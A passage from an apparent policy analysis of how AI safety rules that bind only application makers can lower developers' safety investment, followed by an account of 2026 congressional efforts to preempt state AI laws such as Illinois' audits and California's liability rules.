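The second rule sets a minimum below the safety level the companies would have reached on their own. The developer can now spend nothing, because the law will force its partner to reach 1.8, and the product becomes less safe. When the law binds both companies, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more than they did without a rule. Laufer and colleagues give a larger example with three applications, in which regulating only the application makers made two of the applications less safe.

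This result is narrower than the paper's title, since the harm comes from weak rules that bind only the application maker. California's SB 243, for instance, regulates the operators of companion chatbots. If a state required only those operators to test for flattery, developers of the underlying models might do less to prevent it. The EU Code and the Illinois bill avoid this problem by placing duties on the developer. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safety. Where users prefer to be flattered, a developer may never have invested much in preventing flattery, and so would have little investment to cut.

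### Attempts to override state law

Congress could displace some of these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). At a panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A technology trade group argued at the same event that conflicting state rules would be especially expensive for small companies.

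The same two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve laws that apply to everyone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Ordinary negligence and product liability suits would therefore probably continue. Illinois' audits would be at risk, while SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no duties on developers.

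A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate could affect liability more. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a federal duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A broad override might remove California's AI-specific liability rule that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The effect on ordinary suits would depend on the final wording.

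Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a sweeping federal override of state laws less likely. On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. The full revised text was not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Comparing federal and state protections could be difficult, because the June draft called for federal audits twice a year with only combined findings published, while Illinois would audit once a year and publish a summary for each developer.
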